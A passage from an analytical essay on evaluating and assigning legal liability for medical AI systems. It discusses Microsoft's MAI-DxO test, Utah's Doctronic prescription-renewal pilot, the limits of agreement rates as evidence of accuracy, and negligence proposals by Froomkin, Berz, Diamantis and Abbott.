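Luck does not explain the gap either, because a score of 80 per cent on 56 cases has a margin of error of only about 10 points. The physicians' working conditions are a better reason for caution. All were generalists, 17 from primary care and four from hospitals. They could not consult a colleague, open a textbook or search the internet, where they might have found the published cases. In practice, a family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the right comparison for such a system is one physician or a hospital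 team.

Microsoft's test could not have shown that MAI-DxO was better than a hospital team. Microsoft used the diagnosis published by the hospital's doctors as the correct answer in each case, so the hospitals scored 100 per cent by definition. If MAI-DxO had disagreed with a hospital and been right, the grader would have marked it wrong.

The test also included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so it could not measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a family doctor with vague symptoms and ten of them have a serious disease. If a system detects nine of the ten but also diagnoses a serious disease in 5 per cent of the others, about 50 of its 59 alarms will be false. On a test that included only the ten sick patients, the same system would score 90 per cent. Much of a family doctor's skill lies in recognising the 990 who need no further tests, and the physicians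 could not show that skill here.

The results establish that MAI-DxO is far better than an unaided generalist at solving specialists' cases on paper. Nori and colleagues say they have not yet shown that it works in clinical practice, and they call for studies in everyday clinics. A good study would randomly assign patients to doctors who use the system or doctors who do not, and then count missed diseases, unnecessary procedures and deaths in each group. Without random assignment, healthier patients might choose one group and make its results look better.

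### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot involves real patients. Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with physicians, signed a 12-month agreement with the state in October 2025. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title.

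A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system looks up the prescription in an electronic database. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise, it refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system may renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

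Under the agreement, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5 to 10 per cent each month. Press accounts differ on these details. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article relaying a Politico report, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more advance checks.

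The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, but patients keep their right to sue. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that the company has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. That standard is reasonable for a system about as good as a physician. If the system were far better than a physician, a software fault could make it much worse than usual without bringing it below that standard. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

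The agreement's main measure of clinical quality is the "physician concordance rate", which is how often a reviewing physician agrees with the system. Its other measures include how many requests the system approves, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, and how satisfied patients are. The list gives no pass mark for any measure.

When state officials announced the pilot in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), they planned to track whether patients kept taking their medicine, as well as safety outcomes and costs. About three months after the launch, they had left most measures of benefit to later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then. But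 even if 250 patients had used the system without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still have been as high as about 1 in 80.

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

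### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 per cent to physicians, who considered 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. Together, these figures imply that physicians agreed with about 85 per cent of the system's decisions.

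The state also published a higher figure, 97 per cent, which counts every renewal that either of two physicians accepted. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information before renewing the prescription, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the renewals the first physician accepted to a second, who might object to them.

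The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they knew what the system had recommended when they gave their opinions. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the licensing board about "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. It added that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe, and called for studies of whether the system misses important problems. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that in October the state also announced a network of outside evaluators for its medical pilots.

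### Why agreement cannot reveal superiority

Independent reviewers would remove the bias, but an agreement rate would still not show whether the system was better than they were. Suppose physicians are right about whether to renew a prescription 80 per cent of the time, the system is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01), so they agree in 77 per cent of cases. A system that copied the physicians would agree with them in every case but be right in only 80 per cent. A perfect system would agree with them in only 80 per cent of cases.

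A low agreement rate is just as ambiguous. A system that copied the physicians but reversed 23 per cent of their answers at random would also agree with them in 77 per cent of cases, but it would be right in only 66 per cent. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish this system from the excellent one.

Agreement can still be evidence of competence. If two parties make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, and each is right more than half the time, then each must be right at least as often as they agree. If they agree in 85 per cent of cases, for example, each is right in at least 85 per cent. Utah's reviewers did not form their opinions independently, however, so the state's figures do not guarantee even this minimum accuracy.

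The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, makes a more useful comparison. It reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. This makes some allowance for the physicians' own mistakes. In the example above, two physicians with independent errors would agree with each other in only 68 per cent of cases, so their 77 per cent agreement with the system would suggest that it was more accurate than they were. But the comparison is informative only if the physicians answer without seeing the system's decision, because seeing it makes them agree with it more often. Even then, physicians who trained in similar ways will share some errors, which makes them agree with each other more often and can distort the comparison.

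An evaluator can solve the problem with confirmed outcomes, and needs them only for the cases where the system and the physicians disagree. In 1,000 cases, the excellent system and the physicians disagree 230 times. The system is right in 190 of those cases and the physicians in 40. The difference of 150 cases is 15 percentage points, which is the gap between 95 and 80 per cent. The method works whether or not the errors are independent, because a case on which both agree adds the same amount to both scores. Against the system that reverses answers at random, the physicians would be right in about 184 of the 230 disagreements.

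In a study described in Doctronic's proposal to Utah, the company's system and a clinician reached the same main diagnosis in 81 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. Where they differed, experts judged that the system had performed better in 36.1 per cent of cases, or roughly 34. An agreement score would count all 34 against the system. But the study settled disagreements by expert opinion rather than later facts, so its method would fail once experts could no longer tell which diagnosis was better.

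A prescription renewal is harder to confirm as right, because a patient can follow only one of two conflicting decisions, so an evaluator has to compare large groups. If serious harm followed 1 in 500 renewals by physicians and the system halved that rate, a randomised trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. The first two phases of review in Utah cover 1,250 patients.

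Another Utah pilot would be much easier to grade by results. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed creams and gels for acne after scoring the patient's skin from clear to severe. HealthDay reports that physicians will review its first 500 patients' prescriptions and then at least 10 per cent a month. An evaluator could also score the patients' skin again after three months and compare the scores with those of patients who saw a dermatologist. The evaluator would then have little need to know whether a dermatologist would have chosen the same cream.

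### Whether physicians must confirm every diagnosis

A physician might reply that confirmed outcomes depend on physicians too, because diseases are categories that people define. Doctors define high blood pressure by a threshold and migraine largely by its symptoms. A system that diagnosed migraine in someone with none of the symptoms would be misusing the word rather than making a discovery. Microsoft's test also needed physicians to write the scoring guide, which determined when two differently worded diagnoses counted as the same.

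But defining a disease is different from predicting who has it. Pathologists decide what melanoma looks like under a microscope. A system might still be better than any dermatologist at predicting from a photograph which moles will turn out to be melanoma, and a pathologist could confirm its predictions without being able to make them. Similarly, in Microsoft's test, physicians could tell whether an answer matched the published diagnosis, although the physicians who took the test found that diagnosis only one time in five.

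A tissue result still involves some human judgment, since pathologists disagree about borderline samples. An evaluator can reduce this problem by not telling the pathologists what the system predicted and by following patients to see whether the disease spreads.

Measuring survival requires almost no medical judgment, because a clerk can record a date of death. It can also show the benefit of a system that improves on physicians' categories. Suppose a system divides a cancer into two types that no pathologist can distinguish, and recommends a different drug for each. Physicians could not confirm that the types exist, but a randomised trial could show that patients given the system's choice of drug lived longer than those given the usual treatment. Patients would then have good reason to prefer the system's choice, whatever the law expected of their doctors.

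No later fact can settle whether a treatment was worthwhile. If a drug adds three months of life and causes constant nausea, one patient may be glad of it and another may regret it. Patients can report how they feel, but not how they would have felt without the drug. Agreement among physicians is also a poor guide, because physicians have no more authority on this question than on the value of a patient's sight in *Helling*.

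An AI system that recommends a drug that extends life but has severe side effects combines a prediction with a value judgment, and a developer could be required to separate them. If the system predicts three extra months of life on average and severe nausea in half of patients, researchers can check both figures against what happens to patients who take the drug. The patient can then decide whether the extra time is worth the nausea.

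## The doctor who overrules a more accurate machine

A doctor usually decides whether to act on a diagnostic system's advice, and sometimes she will disagree with it. If she overrules a system with a better record than hers, a court may have to decide whether she was careless. It may also have to decide whether a doctor was careless to follow the system when it was wrong.

### One shadow, two mistakes

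Suppose a hospital uses a system that looks for early tumours in brain scans. It finds 90 of every 100 tumours, while radiologists find 80, and both raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy patients. On one patient's scan, the system marks a small shadow as a possible tumour. The radiologist, Dr Lee, thinks it is a blood vessel and sends the patient home. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that surgeons can no longer remove.

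In the reverse case, Lee suspects that the shadow is a tumour, but the system rates the scan as clear. She accepts the rating, and the patient suffers the same harm.

The system's better record is not enough to blame Lee in the first case or excuse her in the second. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 patients have a tumour, and Lee and the system make their errors independently. The system will mark 18 tumours that Lee misses, but also about 470 healthy scans that she clears. The chance of a tumour is therefore about 3.7 per cent when only the system suspects one, compared with about 1.7 per cent when only Lee does.

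So Lee had good grounds for thinking the shadow harmless in the first case, and the system's rating was probably right in the second. But in both cases the patient needed another test. If a follow-up scan costs £300 and settles the matter, scanning every patient they disagree about costs about £8,100 per tumour found when only the system is suspicious, and about £17,900 when only Lee is. Either is a modest price for the chance to treat a brain tumour. Lee went wrong by choosing between two opinions when she could have checked. Her decision would be much harder if she had to make it at once and no further test existed.

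### How liability could push the doctor out

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), law professors Froomkin and Kerr and computer scientist Pineau predict that American courts will come to expect doctors to use superior diagnostic systems, and that this may eventually harm medicine. They assume a system that diagnoses more accurately than doctors by a statistically significant margin, without making more errors of one kind to avoid errors of another.

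Courts have accepted better diagnostic tools quickly. In 1910 a court in Washington state heard that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and declined to treat the lack of an X-ray as decisive. By 1928 a court in Oregon accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a negligence claim. A diagnostic system could spread faster than X-rays did, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer anywhere. Where professional custom still sets the standard of care, the legal pressure to use the system will come later, once most specialists use it.

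At first, doctors will probably use the system alongside their own judgment. But if the system improves until the doctor adds nothing, relying on it alone will satisfy the standard of care. A doctor who overrules it will take a serious legal risk. Froomkin and colleagues compare her with a pilot who switches off the autopilot in a crisis, from which a court may infer negligence. She would still have to reject a ludicrous diagnosis, but the diagnosis of Lee's shadow was not ludicrous.

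Hospitals also have a financial reason to rely on the system. It is an extra expense unless they employ fewer radiologists, whose median salary in the United States was about $400,000 in 2015. Those who remain will have less time to check each scan, though they may still be liable for what they miss.

As jobs disappear, fewer medical students will choose the specialty, and fewer experts will be left to teach them. This will harm the systems too, because most of them learn from images that experts have labelled. If an engineer invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably recognise a tumour in the new images immediately, but a system needs a new set of labelled examples. The old system could supply the labels only if many patients had both kinds of scan. Photographing a mole twice is harmless, but a second CT scan would expose patients to extra radiation.

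Finally, there may be nobody left who can detect the system's errors. Froomkin and colleagues mention a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a low risk of death. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where most survived, and the model had learned from their survival without taking that care into account. Doctors could spot the mistake because they knew how hospitals treated these patients. The danger grows if systems also choose treatments. If a system gives every patient with a certain cancer the same drug, nobody will learn whether radiotherapy would have worked better.

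They worry that nobody could be confident that the system's accuracy would stay high or keep improving, though they do not claim that it must fall.

This last step is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. A missed brain tumour eventually becomes apparent, and a hospital that follows its patients can count such misses without asking a radiologist to reread the scans. Froomkin and colleagues recognise this, but point out that the evidence may take years to arrive. Courts may also be slow to respond to it. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats would halve deaths during labour. Later studies undermined that claim, yet courts continued to treat monitoring as the standard of care in malpractice cases.

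### How mock jurors judge the doctor

The argument assumes that doctors have reason to fear overruling a machine. Two experiments with members of the public give this some support.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a study in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either the usual treatment or an unusual one, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the system recommended the usual treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, participants showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the usual treatment. A doctor who wants to avoid liability therefore has some reason to follow advice to give the usual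 treatment, but less reason than she might think to reject advice to give an unusual one.

The second experiment is closer to Lee's case. For *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told more than 1,300 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed story, about 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI system, 50 per cent when a system had also missed the bleed, and about 73 per cent when a system had found it. The radiologist therefore fared worse when a system had found the bleed. She was not clearly better off when it had missed the bleed too, because the difference between 56 and 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

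The experimenters also told some participants how often the system's alarms were false. In the brain-bleed story, this information removed most of the extra blame for ignoring an alarm. Lee's lawyer would want the jury to hear that 96 of every 100 such alarms are false. The patient's lawyer could reply that the other four justify a £300 scan.

Participants in both studies read a short account alone. Real jurors hear from experts and argue with each other, which could weaken or strengthen these effects. English doctors face a judge instead of a jury. Under the Bolam test, Lee could defend herself by calling competent radiologists who would also have dismissed the shadow. But a hospital's lawyers and insurers may press doctors to defer to the machine long before any court requires it, and they will probably base their advice on how they expect a jury or judge to react.

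### Whether doctors lose their skill

Evidence that working with AI makes doctors worse is newer. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once they had the system, they used it for some patients and not for others.

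The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

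There are other possible explanations besides lost skill. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, and the patients before and after were different people. The centres also became busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Even with the system switched on, they found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. The system may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A trial could separate these explanations by giving the system to half of a group of doctors for six months and then testing everyone without it.

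In doctors this experienced, a change within three months more likely reflects reduced attention than lost knowledge. They may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a machine that pointed things out, and a few weeks without it might restore the habit. Froomkin and colleagues worry about a slower change that would be harder to reverse, in which a generation of doctors never learns to read a scan unaided. The Polish study can't test that, because all its doctors had trained without AI.

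### What "meaningful" involvement would require

Froomkin and colleagues would change the law before this happens. They consider excusing any doctor who overrules the system unless she was grossly negligent, but they think this would encourage too many overrides and harm patients whom the system diagnosed correctly. They prefer a standard of care that requires both the system and a meaningful review by a physician. Under that standard, Lee would not lose merely because she disagreed with the machine, but she would have to show that her decision was appropriate on the facts.

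They admit that "meaningful" is vague and expect courts to work out the details. They also admit that the rule will be expensive, because hospitals must pay for the machine and the doctor, and some patients may not be able to afford both.

A doctor who sees the machine's answer first may not be much of a check on it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

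Lee made the same mistake when she suspected a tumour and then dropped the idea because the system had rated the scan as clear. For every 10,000 patients, she can find eight tumours that the system misses, but only if she sticks to her opinion long enough to order a test. Her review would be more meaningful if she had to record a diagnosis before seeing the system's. She would then have to read every scan in full, so the hospital would save little of her time.

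Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, suggests making doctors justify their agreement with a system as well as their disagreement. This would remove one incentive to defer, since agreeing would no longer be quicker. He also wants the law to treat the doctor and the AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis, which could spare patients from having to prove which of the two went wrong. But because the unit itself can't pay damages, a court would still have to divide them among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

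The case for reviewing every scan weakens as the system improves. If it found 99 of every 100 tumours, Lee would find fewer than one more per 10,000 patients. But the few tumours that only she could find would be especially valuable for training the next system. Froomkin and colleagues also discuss a tax on medical AI to support a corps of expert radiologists, who would monitor the systems and label new data. For a very accurate system, this looks like better value than having a doctor review every scan. If the corps read 100,000 scans a year without seeing the system's answers, it would find about eight tumours that even the 99 per cent system had missed. At £30 a reading, the work would cost £3 million a year, and the practice would maintain the radiologists' skills. Somebody would still have to follow the patients to discover tumours that neither humans nor machines could see on the scans.

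### Berz's conditions for a duty to follow the machine

Berz disputes the first step of the argument, at least for English law. She holds that a system's better average record cannot by itself oblige a doctor to use the system or follow it. The average shows little about how the system compares with a particular doctor. If Lee finds 93 of every 100 tumours, the system is worse than she is, even though it is better than most of her colleagues. Requiring doctors to defer to the system could also help most patients while harming the few whom the training data covered badly. And a hospital cannot start using such a system right away, since the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary.

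The point about individual doctors is true but awkward as a legal argument. Negligence law holds everyone to a standard of ordinary competence, whatever their ability. If the duty to defer depended on Lee's skill, a weak radiologist would have to defer to a system that a strong one could ignore, and few radiologists know their own detection rate well enough to tell which group they are in.

Berz would recognise a duty only if regulators had approved the system for the purpose and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it. Regulators look mainly at safety and technical compliance, whereas NICE also considers whether a product works well enough to justify its cost. Doctors must also know, before they use the system, what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs poorly. They must also be able to understand, in clinical terms,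 why the system produced each output.

Once these conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the system's advice must give a more specific reason than general unease about the machine. In the first case, Lee would have a good reason if she had noted that the same shadow appeared, unchanged, on a scan from five years earlier. She could also point to evidence that the system does badly with patients like this one.

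In the second case, following an endorsed system would normally count as reasonable. But Berz expects doctors to weigh the system's output against the other evidence, and to consider conventional tests when the stakes are high and the system's reasons are unclear. Lee's suspicion was part of that evidence, so she should have ordered the second scan, as the arithmetic also suggests.

If neither Lee nor the system had suspected anything, the patient would probably have no claim against her. The patient might blame the hospital for using a system that misses one tumour in ten. Berz compares this to *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket club was not liable for a ball that struck a woman in the road outside, because the chance of such an injury was very small. A one-in-ten chance of missing a tumour is far larger, so the hospital's better defence is that radiologists working alone would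 have missed two in ten.

Berz's position is closer to that of Froomkin and colleagues than it first appears. She accepts that endorsement may become custom, and that doctors will then have to justify departing from a system everyone uses. Her first three conditions would delay the pressure to defer but not remove it. Only the demand for an interpretable output gives the doctor a continuing reason to think about each case.

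### Missing records

A patient who sues will need to know what the system showed and what Lee did about it. If the hospital has lost that information, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it.

In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), which Berz cites, an employer had not carried out noise assessments required by law, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, the court declined to infer anything from a missing call log because there had been no duty to keep it. If Lee's hospital deleted the image on which the system marked the shadow, despite a duty to keep it, a judge might infer that the mark was clear enough to warrant a second scan.

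Much then depends on how long the hospital must keep records. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Lee's patient learned of the tumour after a year, so a hospital could meet that minimum and still have no logs to show the court. The patient would have to rely on the hospital's older duties to keep medical records.

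An adverse inference also doesn't help when records are complete but incomprehensible. Froomkin and colleagues explain that engineers can rerun a neural network and trace every calculation in it, yet often cannot extract a short account of why it reached its answer. A hospital could hand over all those calculations, withholding nothing, and the judge still would not understand the network's answer.

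### When nobody can follow the system's reasoning

Three of Berz's conditions can be met without understanding how the system reaches its conclusions. Regulators and NICE can judge the system by clinical trials, and a developer can disclose its training data and its results for different groups of patients. The condition that its output be interpretable is harder to meet.

Berz suggests that a screen could show which of the patient's features mattered most, how uncertain the estimate is and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. She does not ask for a full account of how the system works. For scans, the screen could highlight the region that most influenced the result. This would help Lee if the system had reacted to a smudge at the edge of the image. But if it had detected a texture in the shadow that no radiologist can see, the highlighting would direct her back to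 the shadow, where she had already seen a blood vessel.

The fourth condition fails in that situation, and Berz doubts that a doctor can have a duty to follow a recommendation whose basis she cannot examine. Applied strictly, this view would let Lee ignore the system in the cases where it can detect more than she can, though that ability is the main reason for buying it.

A record of past disagreements could partly replace an explanation. Suppose the hospital could tell Lee that in 488 earlier cases the system had marked a scan that a radiologist thought was clear, and that 18 of those patients turned out to have tumours. She would not know what the system had detected, but she would have a sound reason to order another test, and she could explain it to a judge in a sentence. The hospital would have to follow every patient in that record, including those radiologists had sent home.

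This substitute depends on many similar cases and a later fact that settles each one. Suppose a system recommends immediate brain surgery for a patient with an unusual combination of conditions, but the surgeon believes the operation would kill him. There is no record of similar disagreements and no time for another test. Berz suggests a second medical opinion for serious conflicts, but another surgeon with the same training may be unable to see why the system recommends the operation, for the same reason as the first. She also doubts that patients can choose between two authorities when they aren't equipped to assess either.

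On her account, the surgeon may refuse to operate if his reasons are sound and he records them. That is probably the right rule while nobody can tell whether the system's general record applies to such a patient. But if the system were right in most disputes of this kind, some patients would die because their surgeons had reasonably refused to operate, and their families would have no way to prove it.

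## Diamantis's proposal: judging machines by their rate of injury

A hospital can learn how good a system is by counting its mistakes over thousands of cases, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. In *Reasonable AI* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes basing the legal test of negligence on such a count. A system would be negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and machines doing the same work.

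Diamantis used self-driving cars as an example in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI* (2024). The baseline would be the number of accidents per mile driven in the United States today. A company would pay for the accidents its cars caused if their rate was above that baseline, and would pay nothing if it was below.

### The combined rate

Diamantis thinks that comparing an AI system only with humans, or only with other AI systems, would not work. Human performance is too low a standard, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Comparison with other AI systems is often impossible, because too few of them do the same job to give a meaningful average. Combining humans and machines gives a court a baseline even when the defendant's system is the only machine in the field.

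He also argues that the rule would encourage companies to release every system that makes us safer overall and to hold back the rest. The standard, he adds, would rise as systems improved and spread. Suppose human doctors make 50 serious errors per 1,000 cases, system A makes 10 and system B makes 20. Together they handle a million cases a year, with humans taking most of them at first and A taking most of them later.

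| | Errors per 1,000 cases | Cases at first | Errors at first | Cases later | Errors later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 900,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| System A | 10 | 90,000 | 900 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| System B | 20 | 10,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| All | | 1,000,000 | 46,100 | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |

The combined rate is 46.1 errors per 1,000 cases at first, so B passes easily. When the combined rate later falls to 15, B fails, although its accuracy has not changed.

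The standard rises only when good systems gain customers, even if engineers have already shown that fewer errors are possible. A has made only 10 errors per 1,000 from the start, but in the early period a company could release a system that made 45 and owe nothing to anyone it injured.

Whether the rule encourages the right releases depends on whose work a new system takes over. If it takes cases from everyone in proportion to their share, the combined error rate falls whenever the new system is better than average, as Diamantis intends. But suppose a cheap system that makes 40 errors per 1,000 cases enters the early market. It passes the test, yet every 1,000 cases it takes from A will add 30 errors. In the later market, B fails the test. If its owner withdraws it, patients at clinics that used B and don't have access to A will go back to the remaining doctors, who make 30 more errors per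 1,000 cases than B.

A tiny difference in accuracy can also determine who pays for many injuries. In the later market, the cut-off for B is about 14.4 errors per 1,000, after allowing for B's own effect on the average. B's owner pays nothing at 14.4 but pays for all 1,450 errors at 14.5. An owner close to the cut-off has a strong reason to improve its system, but one well below it has almost none.

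### Why the best system always passes

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. The system with the lowest injury rate therefore passes Diamantis's test, whatever the other rates are and however the cases are divided. If one system handles every case, its rate is the combined rate, so it also passes. A court could leave the defendant's own cases out of the average, but the best system would still do better than the average of its rivals.

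Under Diamantis's rule, a superhuman adviser can be negligent only if a better machine exists, however easily its owner could have prevented its errors. Suppose A's engineers discover that a second check, costing £1 a case, would cut its errors from 10 to 8 per 1,000, and that the average error does £20,000 of harm. For every 1,000 cases, the owner could spend £1,000 and prevent £40,000 of harm to patients. If no better machine exists, an owner who left the check out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula but not under Diamantis's rule.

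In the later market, a botched update could raise A's rate from 10 errors per 1,000 to 35 before A failed the test, causing 20,000 more serious errors a year. The update would also free B's owner from liability once A's rate rose above about 16, because the combined rate would then exceed B's 20.

A fixed threshold would limit this drift but not stop it. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, cites law professor Mark Geistfeld's suggestion that the maker of an autonomous vehicle might owe nothing if the vehicle was at least twice as safe as human drivers. In the example, this would set the threshold at 25 errors per 1,000, and B's result would no longer depend on A's. But A could still become two and a half times as dangerous without breaching the standard.

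The rule is hardest to defend in a case of plain carelessness. If A recommended penicillin to a patient whose notes recorded a severe allergy to it, and she died, A's owner would not be liable. Yet even a surgeon with the best record in the country is liable if he operates on the wrong knee. Diamantis confirmed to Corporate Crime Reporter that there would be no liability if a self-driving car that met his standard malfunctioned and killed someone.

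Diamantis aims to reduce injuries overall, and patients treated by A are far safer than patients treated by doctors. A legislature could also pair the rule with a fund that compensated people without proof of fault. The fund would help the allergic patient's family, but A's owner would have a reason to pay for the £1 check only if its contributions to the fund rose with the number of people A injured.

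### Earlier versions and better designs

One way to repair the rule is to also compare a system with its own earlier versions. If an update raised A's rate from 10 errors per 1,000 to 14, the earlier version would show that 3,200 of A's errors each year were avoidable. The owner could hardly claim that the safer version was impossible or unaffordable, because the owner had been selling that version the month before.

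A court would need about 11,600 confirmed cases from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 14 per 1,000 at the usual significance level. A handles that many cases in under a week, though confirming the outcomes could take much longer.

Comparing a system with its predecessor also creates problems. A company that improved its system quickly would set itself a high standard, while a rival that never improved would face none. A company might therefore withhold an improvement it was not sure it could maintain. An update can also reduce one kind of error and increase another. If it found more tumours but raised more false alarms, a court would have to decide how many extra false alarms were acceptable for each additional tumour found. A company's first system would have no predecessor to be compared with.

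The claimant could instead show that a better design was feasible, even if nobody had sold it. American product law already uses a similar test for design defects. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of finding out how an AI system reached its result, is a smaller obstacle than many lawyers believe, because tests of reasonable conduct and defective design do not depend on how the system made its decision. An engineer could run A with and without the second check on thousands of old cases and count the errors, and neither the engineer nor the judge would need to understand A's medical reasoning.

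The claimant should have to prove that the new design reduces errors overall, not only that it would have prevented her own injury. After any accident, an engineer can adjust a system until it gets that one case right. If the adjustment would have saved one patient and injured two others, the owner was right not to make it. But the owner may be the only one with the computers and patient records to run a proper comparison, in which case the court would have to order the owner to run it.

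### Strict liability and the reasonable computer

Under strict liability, the owner would pay for every injury its system caused. A's owner would then buy the £1 check without being told to, because every £1,000 spent on it would save £40,000 in claims. The court would not need to know that the check existed. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the *Changing Lanes* newsletter, takes this view of self-driving taxis. It opens with an August 2025 verdict that cost Tesla $243 million after a court found its Autopilot system defective.

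Diamantis objects that strict liability would discourage innovation and put domestic companies at a disadvantage in international competition. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues more specifically that strict liability makes machines more expensive than the people they could replace. People are liable only for their careless mistakes, whereas he expects the supplier of a machine to be liable for all of the machine's mistakes.

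Suppose a court would call 8 of the doctors' 50 errors careless. At £20,000 an error, their hospital would pay £160 in damages per case. Under strict liability, it would pay £200 per case for A, although A made one-fifth as many errors. But A would spare each patient an average of £800 of harm, so replacing the doctors would still be worthwhile if patients, or whoever pays for their treatment, could contribute the extra £40. Abbott's objection is therefore strongest where nobody pays for the reduction in harm.

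Abbott would let suppliers escape strict liability by proving that their machine is safer than a reasonable person. The court would then judge the machine's act as if a person had done it, and the supplier would pay only if the act was careless. Later, once machines were safer than people and practical to use instead, he would judge people against machines. Abbott accepts that people could then be liable even if they had done their best. The radiologist who dismissed a shadow that the system had marked would be compared with the system and found to have fallen short.

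Because Abbott judges each act, even the best machine can be negligent. Suppose again that a diagnostic machine fails to diagnose 50 patients, 30 of whom specialists would have diagnosed. If the machine is the best performer, none of the 50 can recover under Diamantis's rule. Under the first stage of Abbott's scheme, the 30 have a good argument that a reasonable specialist would have diagnosed them. That argument works only when somebody can say what a reasonable specialist would have done. Abbott expects that courts will eventually compare computers with other computers. A superhuman adviser's patients could then win if a weaker system would have got their case right. This will sometimes happen, since systems err on different cases, but it won't help patients harmed by errors that only the superhuman adviser could have avoided.

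Strict liability is harder to apply to advice than to cars, because a collision is plainly an injury, whereas a patient can die after excellent advice. If a system correctly recommends an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death, about 20 of every 1,000 patients who follow the advice will die. An owner who had to pay for those deaths would have a reason to make the system advise against operations that patients need. If the owner had to pay only when the advice was wrong, a court would still need somebody who could judge whether it was.

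### Judging the engineers

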